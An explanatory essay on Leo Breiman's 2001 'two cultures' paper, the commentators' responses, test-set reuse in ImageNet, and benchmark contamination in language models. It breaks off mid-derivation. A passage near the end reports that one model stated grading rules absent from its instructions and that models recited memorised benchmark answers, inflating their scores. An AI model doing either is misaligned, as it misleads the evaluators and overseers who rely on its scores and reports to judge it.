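# Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling and the Dispute over Rigor in Deep Learning

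## Breiman's 2001 paper and the terms it uses

The two cultures of statistical modeling are two ways of drawing conclusions from data, which the American statistician Leo Breiman (1928–2005) contrasted in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). In the data-modeling culture, the analyst assumes a random process that could have produced the data and estimates its details. In the algorithmic culture, the analyst looks for a procedure that predicts well and makes no claim about how the data arose. Breiman argued that predictions on new data are the best test of a model, and that statistics had harmed itself by working almost entirely in the data-modeling culture. *Statistical Science* published the paper with comments from four statisticians and a reply from Breiman.

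A similar argument later arose in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks. In this rigor debate, prominent since 2017, researchers dispute whether their field relies too much on methods that work for unknown reasons. The question also matters for oversight, the work developers, auditors, regulators and users do to check and correct AI systems, because they can often test a system without being able to explain it.

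### Nature as a box

Breiman pictured data as coming out of a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs can be seen but whose inner workings are not understood. Input variables x go in one side, responses y come out the other, and nature connects the two inside. For a hospital, x might be a patient's age and blood tests, and y whether the patient survives. Breiman gave the analyst two goals: prediction, which means saying what y will be for future x, and information, which means learning something about how nature ties y to x.

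A data model fills the box with an assumed random process, in which the response depends on the inputs, noise and a few unknown numbers called parameters. *Philosophical foundations of statistics* (Helland, 2026) gives the general form as a family of probability distributions $P^{\theta}$ over the possible observations, one for each value of the parameter $\theta$. The analyst estimates $\theta$ from the data and then runs a goodness-of-fit test, a yes-or-no check of whether the data could have come from the model. Data modelers also look at the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted responses.

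An algorithmic model is a function $f(x)$ that predicts outputs from inputs without trying to describe the natural process that connects them. Its users judge it by its predictive accuracy, meaning how small its errors are on new cases.

Breiman wrote that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data-modeling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one, with many more algorithmic modelers working in other fields. He gave no source for these figures. Bradley Efron of Stanford, one of the paper's four commentators, replied that the prediction culture was much larger than 2%, at least around Stanford. Breiman thought data models were the best choice for some problems, but he objected to statisticians using them for every problem.

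### Four kinds of model

Suppose a city wants to forecast tomorrow's ozone level from today's temperature and wind speed. Linear regression assumes that each input contributes in proportion to its size:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Mx_M + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise, a random draw from a bell curve centered on zero. With invented numbers, the fitted forecast might be 10 + 3 × temperature − 4 × wind speed. On a day with a temperature of 30 and a wind speed of 5, the forecast is 80. Anyone can see from the equation that one more degree adds three units of ozone.

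Logistic regression handles yes-or-no responses, such as whether the city will need an ozone alert. It sets the weighted sum equal to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps the probability $p$ between 0 and 1. If the log-odds are −10 + 0.3 × temperature − 0.2 × wind speed and the wind speed is 5, the chance of an alert is 12% at 30 degrees and 73% at 40.

A decision tree is a branching set of questions. The first might be whether today was hotter than 32 degrees. If it wasn't, the tree forecasts no alert. If it was, the next question is whether the wind speed was below 3, and if so, the tree forecasts an alert. The program that grows the tree searches the available questions for the one that best separates alert days from other days, then repeats the search within each of the two groups.

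A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. One unit might end up with a high output only on days that are both hot and still, and the last layer would combine several such signals into a forecast. Bruce Hoadley, another commentator, mentioned a credit-scoring network with 2,000 weights, each of which means little to a reader on its own.

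### Overfitting, and how to catch it

A flexible model can fit the noise in its data as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. A curve with enough bends will pass exactly through the ozone readings from 20 past days and then miss badly on day 21. To guard against this, the analyst usually fits the model to one part of the data, the training set, and measures its errors on the rest, the test set. Where data are scarce, cross-validation lets every case be used for both fitting and testing. The analyst splits the data into ten parts, fits the model to nine, and measures its errors on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been left out once and averages the results.

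Both methods estimate the same quantity. Breiman's glossary defines it through a loss $L(y,\hat y)$, a measure of how bad the prediction $\hat y$ is when the truth is $y$. For a numerical response the usual loss is $(y-\hat y)^2$; for a class it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If $\varphi$ is the predictor that the analyst built from the training set, its generalization error is

$$E\left[L(Y,\varphi(X))\right],$$

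the average loss over an unlimited supply of new cases. Good predictive accuracy means a low estimate of this number. The definition has a condition built into it, since the training cases and the new cases must be independent draws from the same distribution. Breiman called this the only assumption that theory in the algorithmic culture makes about the data.

### Random forests

Breiman's preferred algorithmic model was the random forest, which he published the same year in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001). It combines many decision trees, each grown with some randomness so that they do not all make the same mistakes.

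1. From the N training cases, draw N at random, putting each one back before the next draw. In this bootstrap sample some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all.
2. Grow a tree on the sample. At each split, pick a few of the input variables at random and choose the best question among those alone. With 20 inputs, one of Breiman's two settings picks five variables at each split, and the other picks a single one.
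3. Let the tree grow to full size, with no pruning.
4. Repeat, 100 times in most of Breiman's experiments. To classify a new case, take a vote among the trees; to predict a number, average their answers.

Breiman's earlier method, bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating), used resampling and voting but not the random choice of variables. He credited the random choice of variables largely to Yali Amit and Donald Geman's work on handwriting recognition. For each training case, Breiman counted the votes of only those trees whose bootstrap samples had missed it, which let him estimate the forest's error without setting aside a test set.

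Breiman proved two things about forests. As the number of trees grows, the generalization error settles toward a limit, so adding trees does not cause overfitting. He also bounded that error. Define the margin on a case as the share of votes for the right class minus the largest share for any wrong class. The strength $s$ of the forest is the average margin, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees in where they go right and wrong. Then

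$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}.$$

With a strength of 0.6, cutting the correlation from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the bound from about 36% to about 18%. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and used it as a design guide. The trees should be individually accurate and make errors on different cases. The random choice of variables is meant to meet the second requirement. In the two-cultures paper, a forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets he tried, though it is hard to follow how 100 trees arrive at a vote.

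### How Breiman came to his view

Breiman started out as a pure mathematician. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1954 and earned tenure at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a probabilist. Bickel (2010) recalls in *Leo Breiman* that Breiman's research there contributed to the Shannon–Breiman–McMillan theorem, a basic result of information theory. Breiman then "got tired of doing theory", as he told his student and collaborator Adele Cutler, and resigned. Charles Stone, a colleague at the time, dates the decision to 1967 in *Selected recollections of my relationship with Leo Breiman* (2011). Breiman had spent seven years as an academic probabilist, and he then worked as a consultant for thirteen. Cutler (2010) notes in *Remembering Leo Breiman* that he had no formal training in statistics and suspects that this partly explains his success.

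Breiman's work included two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the mid-1970s the agency wanted to forecast ozone in the Los Angeles Basin 12 hours ahead, because officials were issuing health alerts only on the morning of the day affected. Commuter traffic hardly varied from one weekday to the next, so the ozone level depended on the weather of the preceding days. Breiman had seven years of readings on more than 450 meteorological variables, and he used the first five years as the training set and the last two as the test set. His team ran large linear regressions, discarded the weaker variables, added squares and products of the rest, and pruned again. The project failed because the final predictor raised too many false alarms. Breiman later regretted that he could not go back to it with newer tools.

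The other project went better. The agency was screening thousands of compounds a year for toxicity, and many toxic compounds contain halogens such as chlorine. A machine could cheaply record a compound's mass spectrum, which shows how often fragments of each weight appear when the molecule breaks up. But only a trained chemist could work out the structure from the spectrum, and there were too few chemists. Breiman's task was to predict from the spectrum alone whether a compound contained chlorine. He had 30,000 compounds of known structure, which he split at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Standard methods require the same list of variables for every case, but the spectra varied in length with the weight of the molecule, so he used a decision tree. His team researched how chlorine affects a spectrum and wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that would apply to a spectrum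 of any length. The tree was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. Both figures matter because a rule that always predicted "no chlorine" would be right for every compound without chlorine but wrong for every compound with it.

Cutler reports that Breiman had thought of using a tree on an earlier job with the same difficulty. He had to identify ship types from radar profiles whose number of peaks changed with the ship's angle. In the late 1970s he described the method to a prominent Berkeley statistician, whose first question was "What's the model for the data?"

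Breiman joined the Berkeley statistics department in 1980. He believed that a model should be judged by its accuracy on a test set, but he found that nearly every article in the journals began by assuming a data model. In 1984 he, Stone, Jerome Friedman and Richard Olshen published the tree method as a book, *Classification and Regression Trees*, and the method became known by its initials, CART. In 1992 he attended his first Neural Information Processing Systems conference, where computer scientists, physicists and engineers were presenting neural networks. He was skeptical at first, but the test-set results convinced him. By 2001 he had seen the standard methods fail on prediction problems in his consulting work, and had watched people outside statistics solve similar problems. His experience is good evidence that the algorithmic culture deserved a place in statistics. It is weaker evidence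 about problems where prediction is not the aim, and few of those appear on his list of consulting projects.

### The four commentators

Breiman wrote that, among his commentators, Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M University and Bruce Hoadley were "more or less in agreement" with him, Efron had "serious reservations", and D. R. Cox of Oxford was in "downright disagreement".

Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose engineers had been choosing models by their performance on a test sample since the 1960s, without claiming that the final formula was correct. He disagreed mildly with Breiman about whether accurate models have to be hard to understand. Parzen welcomed the criticism of standard practice and wanted a wider list of alternatives. Efron, who invented the bootstrap, admired the new algorithms but thought their success called for more theory, to guard against fashion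 and flattering comparisons. Cox, whose model for survival times is standard in medical statistics, held that an analysis should start from a scientific question and that Breiman was attacking a caricature. But he agreed that excluding algorithmic work merely because it has no explicit basis in probability would impoverish the subject.

### Are there two cultures?

Breiman separated the cultures by whether the analyst models the inside of the box, so he counted Bayesians as data modelers. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and updates it as data come in, but must still specify how the data arise given the parameters. In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Olshen objected to grouping Bayesians with frequentists, who treat a parameter as fixed and only the data as random. Breiman's classification holds despite this objection, because the two schools differ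 in how they use a model of the box, and both have one.

Parzen commented that statistics has many cultures. He gave his own approach, built on quantile functions, as an example, and recalled specialist workshops where everyone wonders why other statisticians do not think the same way. He also renamed Breiman's two goals "management" and "science". Breiman replied that he did not much want to argue over the number and liked his division because it was clear-cut. *Data Science* (2025) describes five cultures and finds that they overlap. Any field can be divided more finely, but a longer list does not show that Breiman's question is a bad one.

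Mentch and Hooker (2021) raise a stronger objection in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*. They argue that Breiman confused data models with parametric models, in which the analyst fixes the shape of the relation in advance (a straight line, say) and estimates only a few numbers. The equation $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, with the shape of $f$ left open, is already a data model, and a random forest is one way to estimate $f$. They can cite proofs that, for slightly modified forests, the prediction at a given point follows a bell curve across training samples, so an analyst can attach a margin of error to it as in classical statistics. This support is limited because the bell curve centers on the forest's average prediction, so the result is primarily about the algorithm. Showing that this average matches nature's $f$ requires further assumptions.

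Breiman used "algorithmic modeling" to cover both using an algorithm to analyze data and judging the result by prediction. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, separates the two. An analyst can do either without the other. In Breiman's ozone project, for instance, the equations were linear regressions, his standard example of a data model, yet he listed them among the algorithmic methods of the time, presumably because he judged them only by their forecasts. Hoadley likewise fitted a logistic regression to credit data and kept it because it did well on the test sample, although only one of its 162 coefficients was statistically significant. "Data model" and "algorithmic model" therefore describe what an analyst claims for an equation better than they describe the equation.

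Kass's other complaint is that Breiman held data models to an "unrealizable standard" by treating each one as a claim about the mechanism that generated the data. Most statisticians, he says, use a model as an approximation that serves a purpose, and then test where it fails. His example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the Federalist papers, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace modeled how often each man used 165 chosen words, with a probability distribution that clearly did not describe how either man wrote. They checked whether the answer depended on particular words, errors in the data or the form of the distribution. The evidence favored Madison for all twelve papers, decisively for ten of them.

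The study shows that a data model can be false as a description and still give a sound answer. It is an imperfect reply to Breiman, because identifying the author of an unsigned paper is a prediction problem, close to the kind he liked. Kass was also thinking of the best practice, while Breiman was thinking of the many people who run standard software and publish what comes out. In his reply to Cox, Breiman estimated that they outnumber careful model-builders by at least 100 to 1.

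Models derived from scientific theory fit the division worst. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, call them mechanistic models and give the example of the equations epidemiologists use to track a population through the susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed stages. These models describe the inside of the box, so they count as data models under Breiman's division, but his criticism largely doesn't apply to them. He was attacking formulas that statisticians chose for convenience, and he told Cox that a data model is appropriate where the science is known well enough to determine everything except the parameters.

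Miller and colleagues then mix the types to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes under different meals and insulin doses. Standard time-series models and neural networks often gave absurd answers, such as a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin. A physiological simulator got the direction of change right but was too rigid for readings from daily life, where people misreport meals and their sensitivity to insulin changes over the day. The team kept the simulator but let its settings vary over time, using a simple linear model to govern the variation and a neural network to convert it into physiological quantities. Mixing the types does not guarantee a sound conclusion. A later simulation study found that one such hybrid, built to measure which public policies had slowed COVID-19, was too flexible to separate the policies' effects. But Breiman's question has no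 yes-or-no answer for the glucose model, which describes part of the box using known physiology and leaves the rest to a fitted function.

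## Predictive accuracy as the test of a model

Breiman's case for judging models by their predictions has four premises:

1. A conclusion drawn from a fitted model is about the model. It holds for nature only if the model resembles nature.
2. With more than a few input variables, goodness-of-fit tests and residual plots rarely detect a poor resemblance.
3. If nature and the model receive the same inputs, the closeness of their outputs measures the resemblance.
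4. A test set, or cross-validation, gives a fair estimate of that closeness.

He concluded that analysts should rank models by predictive accuracy, whichever culture the models come from.

### What a significant coefficient proves

Breiman thought it obvious that a conclusion from a fitted model is about the model first, and he complained that statisticians kept forgetting this. His main example is an unnamed statistician's study of whether a university's faculty salaries showed gender discrimination. The statistician went through all the personnel files and recorded each salary and 25 measures of academic performance, such as papers published and teaching record, then fitted a linear regression of salary on these measures and gender. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, meaning that a value that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the linear model were true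 and gender made no difference. Readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination.

The coefficient estimates the pay gap between a man and a woman with the same record only if pay rises in a straight line with each measure. Suppose pay climbs steeply for the most published professors, most of whom are men. A straight line will underpredict their salaries, and the regression can partly make up the difference by raising the predicted pay of all men. Gender could then be statistically significant even at a university that paid everyone by the same rule. According to Breiman, hundreds and perhaps thousands of articles relied on significant coefficients in this way. Their authors mostly checked only $R^2$, the share of the variation in the response that the equation accounts for, and it was often closer to zero than to one.

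Breiman also asked whether the salary files could answer the question, and what a significance test means when the sample is the whole population. These objections don't concern how well the model fits. They support a point Cox made against him, that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than ineffective analysis does.

### Why tests of fit miss bad models

Breiman doubted the reply a data modeler could give, that checking the fit would have exposed a bad salary model. He had once simulated a regression problem with seven input variables and a controlled degree of nonlinearity, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He gave no figures for this simulation, but he also cited theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker. It showed that goodness-of-fit tests have very little power, meaning little chance of detecting a false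 model, unless the analyst specifies precisely what kind of departure from the model to look for.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible departures from the model. With seven inputs, a linear model leaves out seven squares and 21 products of pairs, as well as more complicated terms. Testing for all 28 of these terms at once brings in the noise from every one, so a real departure must be larger to be detected than if the test covered only the term involved. Breiman added that the tests no longer apply once the analyst has used the data to decide which variables to drop or transform, which analysts usually do.

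Residual plots can also miss lack of fit. Suppose a linear ozone forecast is too low on days that are hot and still or cool and windy, and too high by the same amount on days that are hot and windy or cool and still. If the four kinds of day are equally common, the residuals average zero on hot days, cool days, windy days and still days. The pattern appears only when the analyst looks at temperature and wind together. Seven inputs make 21 such pairs and 35 sets of three. William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it could not uncover lack of fit in more than four or five dimensions.

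Even a sensitive test would give only a yes-or-no answer. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions even though both models pass every check, and they cannot use the tests to determine which model is better.

Cox wrote that unfocused tests of model adequacy are rarely helpful, which is close to Breiman's own view. But he objected that Breiman had mistaken a mechanical routine, in which the analyst picks a standard model and runs the standard checks, for good practice. Cox wanted a model to connect with background knowledge and earlier work, to give some hint of how the data arose, and to have parameters that are meaningful in the subject being studied. He also wanted it to fit adequately, but fit was not his main reason for choosing a model.

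In reply, Breiman looked up a worked example in a book by Cox and Nanny Wermuth, on glucose control in 68 diabetes patients, with seven explanatory variables. Cox and Wermuth had fitted linear regressions, checked residual plots and reported an $R^2$ of 0.34, which they called reasonably large for the field. They had not computed predictive accuracy for this example or the chapter's three others. Breiman admitted that it was unfair to judge Cox by a small illustration. He also conceded that simple models can give qualitative understanding when there are too few data to settle a question, and that they are a reasonable basis for policy when a decision cannot wait.

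Cox's criteria are sensible advice for building a model, but they do little to help find out whether a well-built model is wrong. Kass tells doctoral students to find out what it takes to "break" a model, as Mosteller and Wallace did with theirs. This is a real alternative to a test set, but it is so laborious that Mosteller and Wallace needed a whole book to report their checks.

### Comparing the outputs of the two boxes

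Breiman's alternative was to put a case x into nature's box and get y, put the same x into the model's box and get y′, and see how close the two are. A short calculation shows what this comparison measures. Let $f(X)$ be nature's average response to the inputs $X$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise around it. For a predictor $\varphi$, the expected squared error on a new case is

$$E\left[(Y-\varphi(X))^2\right] = \sigma^2 + E\left[(f(X)-\varphi(X))^2\right].$$

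The second term on the right is the average squared distance between the model's output and nature's. The noise term is the same for every model, so ranking models by their error also ranks them by their distance from $f$. If two models have errors of 104 and 109, the first is closer to $f$. But the analyst seldom knows $\sigma^2$, and so usually can't tell from the errors how close either model is. An error of 104 could mean a distance of 4 with noise of 100, or a distance of 54 with noise of 50.

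The distance also measures only outputs, averaged over cases like those in the data. Two boxes can give the same outputs on every case tested and still work differently inside. And, as Cox objected, scientists often want predictions for conditions unlike those that produced the data.

In his reply to Efron, Breiman made the narrower claim that if a model of patient survival predicts only slightly better than the rule "everyone survives", nobody should put much faith in the causes it identifies. This is hard to dispute, but it only makes good prediction necessary for trusting a model's account of nature, and the paper's main argument needs more than that. Breiman went further when he added that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can put in the variables it identifies as important.

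### Is the test set a fair judge?

Breiman relied on test sets and cross-validation to guard against overfitting. Efron and Hoadley both doubted that these methods are as neutral in practice as they look.

Efron wanted more theory behind the new algorithms, and his first rule about how experiments go wrong without it was that new methods always look better than old ones. He thought an honest comparison was very difficult to run, because researchers can easily choose examples that favor the new method or put less effort into tuning the "dull old standard". In one of Breiman's own comparisons, the extra effort went into the competing method. A standard run of his random forest misread 6.2% of a set of handwritten ZIP Code digits, while a neural network handcrafted for those digits misread 5.1%. Readers cannot tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the method and how much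 from the handcrafting.

Efron's second rule is that complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones. He wrote that statisticians could easily check the efficiency of a logistic regression, but that analyzing the limitations of a support vector machine, then one of the best classifiers, was difficult. This supports Breiman's position in one way, since a test set works on any predictor and requires no analysis of it. But if the test score is misleading, users of a complicated method have few other ways to notice.

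Breiman answered that he was a pragmatist who would accept a better method once he had concrete and convincing proof, as he had done with neural networks. He agreed that the new methods needed more theory.

Most algorithms have settings to adjust, and Hoadley said that people in both industry and universities sometimes peek at the test sample while adjusting them. Suppose an analyst tries 100 settings, each with a true error of 20%, on a test set of 1,000 cases. Chance alone moves each measured error by a point or so, and if the 100 results vary independently, the best of them will typically be about 17%. An analyst who reports that figure overstates the accuracy by about three points. Hoadley compared this to the tinkering that spoils goodness-of-fit tests, so Breiman's complaint against data modelers also applies to his own side. Breiman did not address the point in his reply to Hoadley,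 but he told Efron that a random forest has only one setting that matters and is not sensitive to it, which reduces the problem.

Hoadley also pointed out that a test sample usually represents the present population, while clients use the model on a future one. His company rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months for this reason. For one credit data set, he also had test samples from one, two and three years later, which few analysts get. The larger of the two models he was comparing performed better on the original test sample and on all three later ones. Breiman agreed that a model must change to stay accurate in a new context, and thought it should be refitted with data from that context.

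Kass puts the objection more strongly. Cross-validation assumes that the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter, an assumption he accepts in many business and technological settings but finds "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones. In *Comments on "Two Cultures"* (2021), he and Wang give a medical example. A neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays beat radiologists in overall accuracy, but a later study found that it relied partly on clues to which hospital had taken the image, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Those clues would also improve its accuracy on a test set from the same hospitals.

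### The common task framework

Breiman had complained that the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* seldom printed estimates of predictive accuracy. A later search of the journal by He and Wang found the phrase "prediction error" in 16 articles from 1998–2000 and 86 from 2018–2020. Articles containing "logistic regression" rose only from 79 to 138, so the journal's growth alone does not explain the increase.

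Machine learning had already gone further and organized whole fields around test-set scores. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks this was the main reason for the algorithmic culture's success, and that Breiman's paper did not make this clear. He calls the practice the common task framework, a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. An organizer publishes a training set and gives all competitors the same prediction task. Competitors submit their prediction rules to an automated referee, which scores them on a hidden test set. The US defense research agency DARPA adopted this arrangement for machine translation in the late 1980s and later used it for fingerprint recognition and many other problems.

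The framework addresses Efron's first rule fairly well, because each competitor has a strong incentive to tune their own method and none chooses the examples. Donoho's later essay, *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), adds the free sharing of data and code, which lets researchers try to improve on the best existing entry. The Netflix Challenge, which paid $1 million for the best predictions of customers' film choices, had shared data and a common score but little shared code, so teams could not build on each other's work.

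A competition can still measure the wrong thing. In Hoadley's example of credit-card fraud, a client may have enough staff to check only 0.5% of transactions and want to save as much money as possible. The model with the fewest classification errors may not save the most. Netflix never used the winning entry from its competition.

### A new test set for ImageNet

The framework depends on a hidden test set, but researchers have often worked without one. In image recognition, most papers tuned and scored their models on the same public portion of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. After nearly ten years of this, Hoadley's worry about peeking applied to the whole field.

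In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, and compared a wide range of published models on the old and new sets. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labeling instructions, and assembled 10,000 new images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

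To find the cause, they split the difference between the error on the old test set $S$ and on the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are a model's errors over unlimited supplies of images from the old and new sources. The first part, the adaptivity gap, comes from tuning to the old test set. The second, the distribution gap, comes from any difference between the two sources, and the third comes from sampling chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point, so the drop had to come from the other two.

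Comparing models from a whole decade can show whether accuracy fell on the new images because researchers had tuned their models to the old ones or because the new images were harder. If tuning were the cause, later models would have lost more accuracy, because more of their scores would have come from tuning. Instead, later models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test sets went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover almost the original accuracies by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs.

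Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the old images. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Both results support Breiman's proposal to rank models by accuracy, since even a heavily reused test set put image classifiers in nearly the right order. But they also weaken the case for reading 83% as a measure of how well a model recognizes objects, because small differences in how people selected the photographs moved that figure by several points.

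### Language models that have seen the test

Language models face a more direct problem. They learn from web text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. When this happens, which researchers call contamination, the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. The score is then no longer a valid estimate of accuracy on new cases, because the test cases are not independent of the training set. An early sign came in 2024, when researchers wrote a new version of a popular set of school mathematics problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems.

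Coding benchmarks have proved unreliable. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public software projects, in which a model must fix a reported problem and pass a set of tests. OpenAI released it in 2024, after having experts screen 1,699 candidate tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped using it. Top scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole benchmark, so much of the apparent room for improvement did not exist. OpenAI also found evidence that models had been trained on the solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

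Evidence of memorization varies in strength. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models recalled the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. The second figure shows how well models can do without having seen the benchmark task. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers gave models only a task's identifier and a few fragments of the problem report. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed some sign of leakage, which could be as little as naming the right file. For more than 18%, the model could reproduce parts of the actual fix or its tests, which is much harder to explain as a good guess.

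The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model produced both the complete question and the reference answer, and neither was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a misspelling of "example". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong.

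| Base model | HumanEval items recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moved ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the recited problems without relying on memory, so ERNIE's real ability probably lies between its two averages. But its original lead over the other three models is no longer evidence that it is better.

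The same researchers reran 89 coding tasks after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks were harder, as the new photographs were, and Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek. On another benchmark, Kimi stated grading rules that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made those counts, so they are less certain than the word-for-word recitations.

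Contamination does less harm to rankings when it affects every model about equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, since a model that has memorized a question should do worse when the wording changes. They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test set gave an advantage of about 19 points on the original wording, while training on legitimate data gave none. Among 47 public models, rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

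Those 47 models came from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026. The result is compatible with ERNIE's fall, because Xiao and Cheng found that rankings change when some models are much more contaminated than others. On one benchmark, a deliberately contaminated model dropped 17 places after the questions were paraphrased. Their method also missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, and newly written questions were needed to detect them.

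*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across the different kinds of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model. In Breiman's chlorine project, a random split of the data kept the test compounds out of training. Readers of a language model's benchmark score can seldom be sure that the test questions were kept out of training, so they must rely on the developer's account of the training data or write new questions.

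## Prediction, explanation and cause

A test set measures how well a model predicts cases like the ones in it, which was all Breiman's ozone project needed. A traffic planner might instead have asked how much ozone levels would fall if half the commuters stayed at home. Exhaust was the main source of the ozone, but weekday traffic varied so little that the readings contained almost no information about its effect. A model could forecast ozone very well without including traffic. A chemist might have wanted to know how sunlight turns trapped exhaust into ozone two or three hours after the morning commute.

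The agency wants to predict cases like those already observed, the traffic planner wants to predict what follows an intervention or another change of conditions, and the chemist wants to understand a process. Breiman named only two goals, prediction and information. His "prediction" covers both the forecast under normal traffic and the forecast with half the traffic gone, but we can check only the first with a test set of ordinary weekdays.

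### Cox, Efron and Parzen on what statistics is for

Cox gave two examples of predictions that a test set cannot check. One was the future course of the United Kingdom's epidemic of v-CJD, the fatal human disease linked to mad cow disease. The other was how US cancer rates would change if the medical use of X-rays were cut by 10%. In 2001 the epidemic was only a few years old, and the United States had not made the cut. Cox accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may be the better choice when conditions stay the same, as in flood warnings or short-term economic forecasts. But he thought that, without some understanding of the process, predictions become more tentative as conditions move further from those in the data.

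Breiman quoted this passage in his reply and wrote "I agree." He treated such problems as cases of too little data. That describes v-CJD well but X-rays less well, because people who have many X-rays tend to be sicker, and their cancer rate reflects both the radiation and the illness that led to the X-rays. With a million more records of the same kind, researchers could estimate the combined effect more precisely, but they still couldn't separate the effect of the radiation from that of the illness.

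Efron objected that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys aim to identify causes, and he thought the whole point of science was to understand what is inside black boxes. He also noted, however, that researchers are asking for a prediction when they ask whether a drug that did better in 20 patients would do better in all possible patients. A causal claim can therefore be tested by its predictions, as Breiman wanted, provided that the test cases come from the right source. A randomized trial is suitable because the researchers decide who gets which drug.

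Parzen called the two goals "management" and "science". Management seeks practical answers for short-run decisions, while science seeks knowledge that gives understanding and control in the long run. He noted that Student's t-test, now a standard scientific tool, began as a way to make better Guinness. Interventions fit his division badly because he put control under science, but a manager deciding whether to cut prices also needs to know what effects the cut would have.

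### How a false model can predict better

Breiman told Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it identifies as important. Shmueli (2010) explains in *To Explain or to Predict?* why a model that predicts more accurately is not always closer to the truth.

Comparing nature's box with the model's box split the expected squared error into noise and the model's distance from $f$, nature's average response. Shmueli's formula splits that distance in two. Let $\hat f$ be the prediction that an analyst gets by fitting a model to a training sample. Another sample would give a somewhat different $\hat f$, so write $E[\hat f]$ for its average over all samples. Then

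$$f-\hat f = (f-E[\hat f]) + (E[\hat f]-\hat f).$$

The first bracket is a fixed number. The second is the luck of the training sample and averages zero, so squaring the sum and averaging leaves no cross-product. With the noise added back, the expected error on a new case is

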